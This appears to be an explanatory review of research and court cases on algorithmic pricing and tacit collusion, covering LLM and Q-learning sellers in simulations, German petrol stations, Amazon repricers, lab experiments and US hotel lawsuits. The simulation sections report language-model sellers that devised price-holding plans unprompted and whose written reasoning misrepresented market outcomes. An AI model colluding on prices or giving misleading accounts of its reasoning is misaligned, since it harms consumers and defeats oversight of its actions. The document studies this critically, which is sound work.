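In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged less than Gemini on average (1.79 against 1.85) but had a higher profit gain (0.87 against 0.59). When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time.

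These markets therefore seem to depend less on retaliation than those Fish and colleagues studied. If three sellers charge 2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50, and the models rarely made cuts that large once prices had settled. But Lee recorded only undercuts that arose in normal play, so the study doesn't show how the models would react to a large one.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that two sellers instructed to be patient kept prices above the competitive level. This effect was weaker when the sellers differed in patience, but not when they differed in model size, perhaps because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

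### The same model with high or low prices

The information a firm gives its pricing model can matter as much as its choice of model. Bichler and colleagues tested this in a market where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. In one set-up, the model named a price every round after reading the full recent record, including its rival's prices. In the other, it received a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds, without its rival's prices, and returned a probability for each possible price, which the software used to draw prices at random. Buyers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the first set-up and 95 per cent when both used the second.

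The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products, where the first set-up had led to roughly the monopoly price. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the price index. With all the changes together, the index fell to 0.13. Each figure comes from only five runs, which varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

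Hiding prices was less effective when the two sellers used different set-ups. In one run, a model with the full record faced a model that saw only its own results. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second sold just below it. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, compared with 0.356 when both models could see prices. The monopoly price was 0.36, and the competitive range ended at about 0.13. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also kept prices high in this market. Without reasoning, both sellers stayed at the monopoly price and split the profit. With moderate reasoning, the market price was 0.34 and one seller took 96 per cent of the profit. Each result comes from a single run, so it shows that an outcome is possible but not how common it is.

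Firms may have a reason to adopt language models even where the models do not raise prices. Over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learning programs, a model in the second set-up took 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit because it adapted faster and undercut them. Language models largely lost this advantage against programs that calculate what every price would have earned. One such program took 71 per cent of the combined profit when competing with a model in the first set-up.

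### What the written reasoning shows

Unlike a Q-learning table, which contains only numbers, a language model can write down reasons for its prices. Fish and colleagues tested whether those reasons affect the prices. They rewound a session to an earlier point, replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let the session continue. The model then charged substantially more. Passages about undercutting made it charge less. Concern about price wars can therefore cause higher prices, a link that is hard to establish from surveys of human managers.

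The experiment does not show that a model's explanation is complete or true. Lee cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that the reasons models gave did not always match what had produced their answers. What the sellers wrote in Lee's own markets is also a poor guide to the prices. Half of the runs with four DeepSeek sellers ended close to the competitive price, yet the sellers described the result as tacit collusion. In four of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers, prices froze at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its competitive profit, and the models called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

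Such text also doesn't show what the firm wanted. In these experiments the researchers asked only for profit, and the model itself came up with the plans to hold prices or avoid a price war. A firm's logs might show what its managers could have known about the software, but only if the text reflects what the software does. Searching the logs for suspicious words would miss some of the worst outcomes. The GPT sellers used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in only 0.1 per cent of their notes, yet on their own they charged the highest average price of any group in the experiment.

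## Petrol stations in Germany

All the sellers described so far competed in simulated markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) gave the first evidence from a real one. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers found that stations that adopted it raised their margins, but only if they had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted it. Programs that had learned not to compete with each other would produce this pattern. But nobody had recorded which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the prices.

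### Every price on record

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt. They must now do so within a minute. Websites, phone apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. The authorities introduced the system because they worried about high prices and tacit collusion, and hoped drivers would seek out cheaper petrol. The system also lets each station see its rivals' prices almost immediately, which removes the secrecy that Stigler thought made collusion hard.

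Assad and colleagues' draft of January 2021 uses data on 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They measured each station's margin, which is the price of petrol minus taxes and the regional wholesale price. The average was 8.3 cents a litre, at a pump price of €1.36. Stations have to pay staff and other costs out of this margin. The researchers treated each postcode as a market. Of the 5,781 postcodes, 2,094 had one station and 1,307 had two.

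Software suppliers advertised programs that take in a station's own prices and sales, its rivals' prices, the weather and traffic. One supplier mentioned avoiding price wars as a benefit, and another stated that 80 to 90 per cent of station owners kept the program's default operation. Suppliers reveal little about how their programs learn. The Danish firm a2i has published an outline of its method, in which a neural network learns from past data how prices affect results. The firm mentions no deliberate price experiments in the outline, so its program may have little in common with the Q-learning sellers of the 2020 experiment.

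### Finding the stations that used software

A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that a2i's program had been on sale since the summer, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. The researchers had no customer lists, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) also describes this approach.

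The published version uses four pricing habits:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to a rival's price change
- how strongly it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

For each habit, the researchers tested every week as a possible break and kept the one that best divided the station's record into two periods. A single break could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its breaks came within four weeks of each other. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary of the study that about 20 per cent of stations met this test and that most breaks came in the summer of 2017.

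The 2021 draft used three habits, with the average size of price changes instead of the reactions to oil prices and weather. Stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from six changes a day to nine. Those with a break in how fast they reacted to a rival went from 64 minutes to 54. These changes are noticeable, but a person could still keep up that pace.

The two-break rule is less strict than it sounds, because a station could meet it by chance. In the draft, 13,133 stations had a significant break in at least one habit. If a station had three breaks at random times over the three years, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other about 15 per cent of the time. With four breaks, this would happen about 27 per cent of the time. Many stations probably did not have a significant break in every habit, so chance alone would flag a smaller share of them.

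The timing is better evidence, because more than half of the adopters' break dates in the draft fell in the spring or summer of 2017, only a sixth of the period. But mid-2017 is also the middle of the data, and a search for a single break tends to place a slow, steady change near the middle. So some of the apparent adopters may be stations whose pricing changed gradually for other reasons.

### Using the brand's decision

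A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because adopters were in denser areas and had more competitors before the software arrived. A station might also buy software because its margins are under pressure, or because it has an unusually good manager. In the 2021 draft, the simple comparison showed almost no effect on margins.

The study therefore used an *instrument*, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but does not affect its margin in any other way. The instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. A brand's headquarters can train staff and help pay for equipment, and it is unlikely to do so because of conditions at one particular station. In the draft, an increase of 10 percentage points in this share raised a station's chance of adopting by 6.5 percentage points.

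In a made-up example, 60 per cent of brand A's stations and 10 per cent of brand B's adopt the software, and average margins then rise by half a cent more at brand A. If the brands differ in no other relevant way, the extra 50 percentage points of adoption caused the extra half cent, so adoption raises a station's margin by 1 cent. The actual analysis applies this reasoning to many brands at once and allows for permanent differences between stations, nationwide changes from month to month, and local conditions such as population and weather.

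The method fails if a brand that promotes the software changes something else at the same time, such as its discounts or general pricing strategy, because the effects of both would be attributed to the software. As a check, the authors replaced each brand's adoption with another brand's and found no effect, as they should. This makes a coincidence of timing less likely, but does not rule out other changes within the same brand. A more helpful check here used the quality of local broadband as the instrument, because the software needs a good connection, and gave similar, somewhat larger results.

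Counting some adopters as non-adopters can make an estimate that uses an instrument too large. Assad and colleagues write that it would push their estimates towards zero, but that is true of a simple comparison. Suppose the break test finds only half of the adopters in the example. Measured adoption is then 30 per cent at brand A and 5 per cent at brand B. The same half cent now appears to come from a difference of only 25 points in adoption, so the estimated effect doubles to 2 cents. The software may therefore have raised margins by less than the published percentages.

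### Where margins rose

The estimates changed as the authors revised their method:

| Version | Breaks required | Average rise in margins | Rise where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2020 | not given in the abstract | 9%, only with local rivals | 28% (two stations) |
| Draft, January 2021 | two of three | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Published version, as summarised in 2023 | two of four | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

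The figures from Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper are still cited. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for example, cites 9 and 28 per cent. The Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024) gave 30 per cent for markets where every station adopted algorithmic pricing when it announced a talk by Ershov.

A large percentage rise in margins means a much smaller percentage rise in the pump price. Fifteen per cent of the average margin is about 1.2 cents a litre. In the 2021 draft, prices rose by 4 cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. That adds €2, or about 3 per cent, to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

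Comparing stations with and without local rivals helps separate the software's effect on competition from its other effects. Software could also raise margins by forecasting demand better or tracking wholesale prices more closely, but a station with no competitors would benefit from that too. In the draft, margins rose by 0.9 cents a litre at stations with a rival in the same postcode and by 0.3 cents at those without one. The highest prices at stations without a rival fell slightly.

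The estimate of 0.3 cents is imprecise, however. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 cents to a rise of 1.3 cents, so the true effect could be as large as at stations with rivals. Many of the 2,094 stations alone in their postcode also had a competitor just outside it. About 94 per cent of all stations had another within 5 kilometres, so more than half of these 2,094 must have had one too. The authors' main results held when they counted only stations within 1 kilometre as rivals.

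The results from markets with two stations are harder to explain by better forecasting. When only one station adopted a pricing algorithm, average margins in the market did not change significantly. The rival's margins did not change significantly either, so there was no clear evidence that the adopter had gained at its expense. When both stations adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents, or 38 per cent. But in the draft, both adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets, and the 95 per cent interval for the increase runs from about 10 to 66 per cent. The evidence that margins rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they rose.

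### Slow price rises and quick price cuts

In the markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins took about a year to rise substantially. The 2021 draft also tracks how often, over the same period, a station answered a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes. It tracks undercutting too, measured as the share of days on which the station that was usually more expensive charged less than the other.

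| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin | Cuts answered within five minutes | Days with undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 cents | +6 points | −3 points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 cents | +8 points | −6 points |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 cents | +23 points | −21 points |

Stations did not become quicker to follow a rival's price *rise*. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival always follows. The 21-point fall in the last row cannot be literally correct, because undercutting occurred on only about 10 per cent of days in markets without software. Few markets had both stations using the software for more than a year before the data end, so the late estimates are particularly uncertain.

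The paper interprets the delay as a sign of learning. It notes that profits in the 2020 experiment barely changed for more than 500,000 rounds, which would take at least a year if a round lasted a few minutes. But the German stations that began changing prices more often still changed them only about nine times a day. If each change counts as a round, 500,000 rounds would take about 150 years. So if learning does explain the delay, the programs must have learned much faster than the Q-learning sellers in that experiment or trained on other data first. Managers may also have needed time to trust the software and let it control more of their prices. Human cartels can be just as slow, and the paper cites vitamin and bread producers that took a long time to raise prices.

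They also use the delay as evidence against a more innocent explanation, that the programs were bad at competing. If that were so, they argue, margins would have been high from the start and then perhaps fallen as the programs improved. This does not hold for every kind of mistake, since prices in Baek and colleagues' model can start below the competitive level and end above it.

### From higher margins to tacit collusion

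The quick replies to price cuts are the most direct evidence of a reward-punishment scheme. Suppose two stations each sell 3,000 litres a day at a margin of 11 cents a litre and earn €330 each. If one cuts its price by 1 cent and its rival does nothing all day, it takes 600 litres of the rival's sales and earns €360. If the rival matches the cut within five minutes, the first station sells about as much as before and earns only about €300. A station that expects this response will not cut its price.

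But matching the cut is more profitable for the rival even if it does not care about deterring the next one. It earns €300 by matching, whereas if it keeps its old price it sells 2,400 litres and earns €264. A station that considers only today's profit would therefore respond in the same way as one that wants to punish undercutting. Clark and Ershov call the pattern only "somewhat analogous" to collusive punishment.

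The authors treated a sudden improvement in reaction speed as one sign of adoption, so it is unsurprising that adopters react faster. This does not explain why they became faster only at following price cuts, or why the effect was much larger when both stations had adopted.

The public data contain prices but not sales, so researchers cannot easily estimate demand. Without such an estimate, they cannot calculate the competitive price or test whether a station could have earned more by undercutting. They can only compare margins with those of stations that seemed not to use the software, and those margins may already have been above the competitive level. Since 2015, for example, Shell had promised its loyalty-card holders that it would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and other researchers found that this quickly raised average prices. Assad and colleagues' results for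 software held when they left out Shell and its competitors, but this does not show that the remaining stations priced competitively. Nobody has run a forced-undercut test on the programs at these stations.

The prices also don't show whether neighbouring stations used separate software. If they bought the same supplier's program, that alone could have aligned their prices. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that is sceptical of new rules on pricing algorithms, cites the German research as an example of concern about competitors using the same software. Clark and Ershov leave both possibilities open and recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software stations use, because shared and separate software call for different remedies.

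*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore overstates the evidence in saying that the German results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. The results are reasonably good evidence that software reduced competition between neighbouring stations, but weaker evidence of how it did so. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

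### New rules since 2026

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. The rule comes from the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), passed during an energy crisis. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that the rule increased average petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents a litre and had no significant effect on diesel. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* similarly finds that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents.

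This is more than the average increase that Assad and colleagues attributed to software, even where both stations had adopted it. It came from a rule that applies to both people and programs. The reason may be that a station that cuts its price in the afternoon now cannot raise it again until noon the next day, so a cut is riskier. Anyone who repeats the 2024 study with newer data will have to separate the effect of this rule from that of the software.

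## Online sellers and laboratory markets

Assad and colleagues had to infer from prices which German petrol stations used software. Studies of online sellers have better records, and some show exactly when a seller switched its software on and which rule it chose. When prices are high in a market with pricing software, the software may have nothing to do with it, it may be following a rule that a person wrote, or it may have learned by itself to keep prices high, as programs do in the simulations. The online studies give good evidence that software sometimes raises prices and sometimes lowers them, but very little evidence that learning is the reason.

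### What sellers can buy

In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) surveyed 185 products, from 130 firms, that automatically change online sellers' prices. They distinguish software that follows fixed rules from software that learns. Suppliers advertised 55 per cent of the products as using AI and 27 per cent as self-learning. Calzolari and Hanspach could not check these claims, and they counted products rather than users. Amazon's free tool follows fixed rules. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) write that rule-based tools remain far more common in e-commerce than learning ones.

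### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Amazon lists all offers of the same product on one page and gives one of them the Buy Box, the prominent button through which shoppers make more than 80 per cent of purchases. The cheapest seller usually gets it. Musolff estimates in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion* that a seller loses more than half of its demand from the Buy Box if a rival cuts its price by 1 per cent.

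Musolff's data come from a company that provides repricing software to Amazon sellers. Between August 2018 and March 2020, the company received 1.3 billion notices of price changes, covering about 860,000 products. Musolff compared more than 27,000 offers before and after their sellers switched the software on, allowing for permanent differences between offers and for general changes over time. A seller's own price fell by about 7 per cent immediately. Musolff estimates that, in full, the software lowered the seller's own price by 17 per cent and the market price by 10 per cent. Prices had been steady in the two weeks before activation, so the software probably caused the fall, at first making this market more competitive.

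Undercutting works well against rivals that rarely change their prices, but when two programs undercut each other, their prices soon fall to cost. Software companies therefore offer a *resetting* rule, which undercuts until the price reaches a set minimum and then jumps back to a maximum. A simple example from Musolff's model shows why this can be profitable. Suppose two sellers have no costs, 20 − p buyers will buy at a price of p, and all of them choose the cheaper seller. The monopoly price is 10, which brings in a total profit of 100. The sellers take turns changing their prices. One always charges 1 less than its rival. The other does the same, but jumps to 16 whenever undercutting would bring its price down to 4.

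After each jump, the undercutting program follows its rival up to 15, because its rule is to stay 1 below. The two then gradually lower their prices to 5 before the next jump. Over the whole cycle, buyers pay 9.6 on average, close to the monopoly price, and the sellers together earn 89 per round. The undercutter earns about 50 of this and the resetter 38, since the resetter makes no sale in the round when it jumps. Neither program punishes the other. The high prices depend on the sellers using different rules, because in this model two resetters or two undercutters would compete prices down to cost.

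In Amazon markets with fewer than six serious competitors, the market price eventually rose by 11.4 per cent after a seller adopted a resetting rule. The effects were weaker and less clear in more crowded markets. The resets probably caused at least part of the rise, although sellers might also adopt them when prices are about to rise anyway. The evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which the repricing company's system was sometimes overloaded and skipped scheduled resets. On days when the resets went through, the resetting seller's price was about 8 per cent higher than on days when they did not, and the Buy Box price was about 2 per cent higher. The overloads came mainly from activity on unrelated products, so these differences are hard to explain without the resets.

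This is the clearest field evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but people designed the rules that raised them. Musolff reviewed the products of leading repricing companies and found that all offered undercutting and most offered resetting. One company, Informed, advertised a reset during the hours with the fewest sales "in order to help drive prices up".

Price cycles were still rare. Using a strict detection method, Musolff found at least one offer cycling only about 2 per cent of the time, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller using repricing software. But the method cannot detect every way of avoiding competition. Two programs that match each other's prices may settle near the monopoly price, and without good data on costs, their steady prices would look competitive.

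### Fast and slow retailers

Software can also raise prices simply because some sellers react faster than others. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines at five large American online retailers. Some retailers updated prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. The faster retailers reacted to slower rivals' price changes and charged substantially less.

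The market from the earlier section shows how this can raise all prices. Each seller has no costs and sells 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price. The competitive price is 3.33, and each seller earns 22.22. Suppose one seller changes its price weekly, while the other can react within the hour and always charges the price that earns it the most given the slow seller's current price.

1. If the slow seller raises its price, the fast one finds it profitable to raise its own a little too. The slow seller therefore loses fewer customers than it would to a rival that kept its price fixed.
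2. Knowing this, the slow seller charges 3.57. The fast seller responds with 3.39.
3. If the fast seller's price stayed at 3.39, the slow seller could cut its own to 3.35 and raise its profit from 22.32 to 22.42.
4. But the fast seller would respond within the hour by cutting its price to 3.34. The slow seller would then earn only 22.23 for the rest of the week, so it keeps its price at 3.57.

Both prices are now above 3.33, and both sellers earn more than before. The fast seller charges less than the slow one but earns more, at 23.02. It responds to a price cut because that is its most profitable reply, not to deter the next cut, so this is ordinary competition between sellers with different technology.

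The increase is small in this example, but it can be larger if the fast seller commits to a rule. If its software always matches the slow seller's price, the slow seller does best by charging 5, the monopoly price, and both earn 25. The fast seller could then earn more for a while by undercutting, so this outcome lasts only if it keeps to the rule. In Brown and MacKay's model, firms choose such rules instead of prices, and even simple rules can raise prices without collusion.

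In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown warn that a fast pricing program may look competitive because its own price is low, even as it leads to higher prices for everyone. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) adds that a single firm with better software can start this process, whereas collusion requires some coordination between firms.

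The price data support only part of this account. They show that the retailers differ in speed and that the faster ones charge less, as the model predicts. However, retailers with low costs might both charge less and be more willing to invest in fast software. The conclusion that all retailers' prices are higher than they would otherwise be depends on the model, which does not require the pricing programs to learn.

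*Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting, 2024) studies automated pricing on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. According to Calzolari and Hanspach, more than half of the sellers there may use pricing algorithms, and their effect on margins depends on the structure of the market. They add that simple rules can produce the price patterns researchers use to identify algorithms on Bol.com, so those patterns are not evidence of learning.

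### Programs that also bid for advertising

Sellers on Amazon also bid for advertisements that put their products at the top of the search results. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, let two Q-learning programs choose both a price and a bid. The study used the demand formula of the 2020 experiment, but varied the share of shoppers who looked only at the advertised product. When all shoppers looked at both products, the programs charged about 1.70, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. As the share who looked only at the advertised product grew, the programs' prices eventually fell below the competitive level.

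Competing sellers bid heavily for shoppers who see only one product, and pass the cost on in their prices. When the programs learned to bid less, the sellers' costs fell and so did their prices, which brought more customers to the platform. Zhao and Berman show that even two sellers that openly fixed both prices and bids would charge less than competing sellers if enough shoppers looked only at the advertisement.

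The programs compare well with competition here partly because the competitive price includes what sellers spend bidding against each other. If sellers kept their bids low but still competed on price, buyers would usually pay less, and never more, than when sellers collude on both bids and prices.

Zhao and Berman also analysed Amazon data for more than 2,000 search terms and about 2 million products. They estimated how hard it was for shoppers to compare products, and inferred the use of algorithms from how sellers' prices moved together. Prices were lower where algorithm use was heavy and products were hard to compare, as the simulation predicts. This correlation does not show that the sellers' programs had learned to bid less.

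### People who can delegate to a learned program

In most of the simulations, every seller uses a program and nobody interferes with it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* tested what happens when people can choose. The researchers gave participants the forgiving program described earlier, which had learned its one-round punishment through Q-learning. They switched off its learning before the experiment, told participants how well it had performed, and let them practise against it.

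The 300 participants played five repeated games in pairs, with a new partner each time. The monopoly price was 4, and prices up to 2 counted as competitive. A third of the participants set all prices themselves. Another third could let the program make all their decisions for a whole game, and did so 53 per cent of the time. The rest could have the program recommend prices, which they could overrule at any time, and they chose to receive recommendations 82 per cent of the time. Both groups with access to the program delegated less from game to game. The table shows the average market price, which is the lower of the two sellers' prices.

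| Role of the program | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Sets all prices for those who delegate | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recommends prices to those who accept help | 2.1 | 2.2 |

People without the program learned to cooperate, and by the last game their prices were the highest. The price was always 4 when both sellers delegated completely, but only about a quarter of pairs did so after the first game. In about half of the pairs, only one seller delegated.

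In 35 per cent of these mixed pairs, the person repeatedly undercut the program, waiting out its one-round punishment each time. A person who always did this earned an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from cooperating, but cut the delegating partner's profit from 120 to 15. The researchers conclude that these participants wanted to beat their opponent, even if it meant earning less themselves. Delegating earned more on average whatever the partner did, but people who had lost money this way had a reason to stop delegating.

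When participants could overrule the program, they often disrupted its punishments by charging more than the recommended price of 1. This prolonged the punishment, which ends only when both sellers charge 1. When the program recommended 4 again, participants often charged less.

Unlike the field studies, this experiment tested a program known to have learned a collusive strategy. It shows that such a program can keep prices at the monopoly level when neither seller intervenes, and that making it available can lower prices when at least one does. The first result resembles the German finding that margins rose only if every nearby station had adopted pricing software. The second may not predict firms' behaviour well, because firms may be less spiteful than laboratory participants.

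The type of punishment also matters. In a laboratory market with three sellers, *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* found that recommendations with a mild punishment lowered prices. A stricter strategy produced a wider range of results, including more collusive ones.

### People who write the rules

Hillenbrand and colleagues studied the more common situation, in which a seller sets up a fixed rule. They recruited participants online and analysed data from 966 of them, in pairs that stayed together for five games. Each participant used a dashboard modelled on commercial products to choose a starting price and to specify what the program should do after winning or losing the Buy Box. The two programs then competed for 50 rounds without further intervention. Prices could range from 2, the competitive price, to 10. The researchers varied the help that participants received:

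| Help with designing the program | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| Warning, and a chatbot that encourages cooperation | 4.15 |
| Warning, and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Advice to use the same cooperative rule, with a button that sets it up | 5.28 |

The neutral chatbot made no significant difference, and the cooperative one added nothing to the effect of the warning. The button set up a "tit-for-tat" rule with a starting price of 10. Such rules made up 40 per cent of programs in the group given the button, compared with 8 per cent among participants without help. Participants rarely built their own resetting rules like those on Amazon, but chose one 30 per cent of the time when the menu offered it.

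Because the assignment was random, the dashboard's design must have caused these price increases. Commercial repricing companies use similar warnings and ready-made rules, and have an incentive to do so if higher profits keep customers subscribed.

Much of the largest price increase depended on both sellers getting the same advice. Hillenbrand and colleagues matched the programs that participants had built in the first game with programs from the group without help. In these pairings, programs from the group with the button raised the average price by only 0.63, about a third of the 1.85 in the main experiment.

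The researchers also had language models design rules on the same dashboard. Meta's Llama 3.3 reached lower prices than people without help. Zhipu AI's GLM-5, when allowed to reason at length first, reached higher prices than any group of people, mostly with tit-for-tat rules and high starting prices.

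## American lawsuits and statutes on shared pricing software

Competing American hotels, landlords and petrol stations buy pricing software from the same suppliers, so they can get the same pricing advice. Customers and state and federal authorities have sued over this software. Most of these cases depend on whether competitors that use the same software have made an agreement with each other.

### Why parallel prices are lawful

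Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the cartel law of 1890, forbids every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read these words as requiring an agreement between separate parties. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and some neighbouring states, describes such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A firm that raises its price on its own does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

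The agreement can be unspoken, in which case lawyers call it tacit. Tacit collusion in the economists' sense, however, involves no agreement and is generally lawful. The 2026 opinion quotes an earlier ruling that firms in a concentrated market may keep prices at "supracompetitive levels" without acting in concert. Each firm can see that its rivals would match a price cut, so none makes one. A court that punished this would in effect order firms to ignore their rivals when setting prices.

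Customers rarely have direct proof of an agreement, so they usually rely on parallel conduct, such as prices that rise together, and on additional evidence that courts call *plus factors*. The Third Circuit lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors assuring each other of what they will do. In a market with few sellers, the first two prove little, because firms that watch each other without agreeing also have reason to keep prices up.

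An agreement on prices between competitors is illegal *per se*, meaning that a court does not ask whether it did any harm. Courts judge most other restraints under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Competitors that use the same pricing software may be part of a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement. The hub is a firm, such as a supplier, that deals separately with several competitors, which are the spokes. The arrangement is price-fixing only if it has a *rim*, an agreement among the competitors. Ten hotels that each buy the same program have ten contracts with the supplier, but they may have no agreement with each other.

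### Las Vegas: the same adviser, no shared secrets

Two groups of hotel guests have sued the software supplier Cendyn under these rules over its GuestRev program, which recommends room prices. Both cases reached an appeals court at an early stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would plausibly amount to a violation, so neither court has determined how the software works.

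The first group had stayed at hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. They alleged that the hotels continuously gave GuestRev their own prices and occupancy figures, and that a companion tool added rivals' publicly advertised prices. Cendyn had advertised that its clients accepted the recommended prices 90 per cent of the time. The guests did not allege that the program used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

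The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. The trial judge dismissed this claim, and the guests dropped their appeal on it. Their remaining argument was that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*.

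The judges reasoned that a licence restrains trade in hotel rooms only if it reduces the hotels' incentive or ability to compete. In their view, higher prices alone did not prove harm to competition. They compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells every hotel on the Strip what visitors want. If visitors like to sleep late, several hotels may start charging for a late check-out, but each still gains by offering a better deal than its neighbour. The licences did not require any hotel to follow the recommendations or prevent it from using other software.

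The Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels. It also accepted that hotels would break the law if they agreed to follow even nonbinding recommendations. It did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing over its pricing decisions completely. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The comparison with research is weaker for pricing than for check-out times. A hotel that learns what visitors want still has as much reason to undercut its neighbour, but a program that sets prices for both hotels could be designed to avoid undercutting. The court did not have to consider such a design because the guests had not alleged that the program was designed to do more than seek profit for each hotel.

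### Atlantic City: the alleged pool of data

The second group of guests sued Cendyn and the operators of casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey. They alleged that each hotel gave the software current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, that the software used these together with the same kind of data from competitors, and that every hotel knew this. According to the guests, the hotels accepted the recommended prices 90 per cent of the time, staff needed special permission to override a price, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so.

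Casino-hotels have an unusual reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. In 2017 gambling brought in about 72 per cent of the Atlantic City industry's revenue and rooms only 11 per cent. Yet the guests who sued pointed out that most of the hotels raised their average room rates by $15 to $60 between 2017 and 2019, while occupancy fell. In 2022 the hotels together let 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them.

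The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of a "rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The hotels had adopted the software over 14 years and could still set their own prices, and in the judge's view the guests had not adequately alleged that Cendyn pooled the data. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed this decision. It held that the relevant parallel conduct was the hotels' continuing use of the software from 2018, rather than their purchases of it at different times. It also held that the guests could not be expected to explain how secret software worked before they had a chance to obtain documents about it.

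Being free to override the software's prices did not protect the hotels either, because an agreement between competitors on prices is price fixing even if they sometimes depart from it. A former Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. The judges found that this statement, the data exchange and the sudden change in pricing supported an inference that the hotels had a common plan.

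The court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' refusal to cut prices while rooms stood empty. The simulations suggest two other explanations that require no agreement. Each hotel may have expected the others to match a cut, or none may have discovered that a cut would be profitable. The alleged exchange of private data is stronger evidence of collusion, because a hotel has little reason to let its rivals benefit from data on its current bookings unless it expects something in return.

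The ruling is also narrower than its language about AI suggests. The International Center for Law & Economics asked whether petrol stations that put the same pricing formula into a spreadsheet would become a cartel. The judges replied that the guests had alleged much more than the use of identical tools. The court did not decide how Cendyn's program works, and the guests will need stronger evidence at the next stage.

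### Do the two rulings conflict?

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together restrained trade | Hotels agreed with each other through the software |
| Rivals' private data used in recommendations | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's advertising | 90%, according to the guests |
| Hotels could override prices | Yes | Yes, with alleged obstacles |
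| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case continues |

Lawyers disagree about how much the courts' rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might have to settle. Paul, Weiss's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) stresses that the Ninth Circuit never ruled on a hub-and-spoke claim. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement can survive only if a supplier allegedly pooled competitors' sensitive private data.

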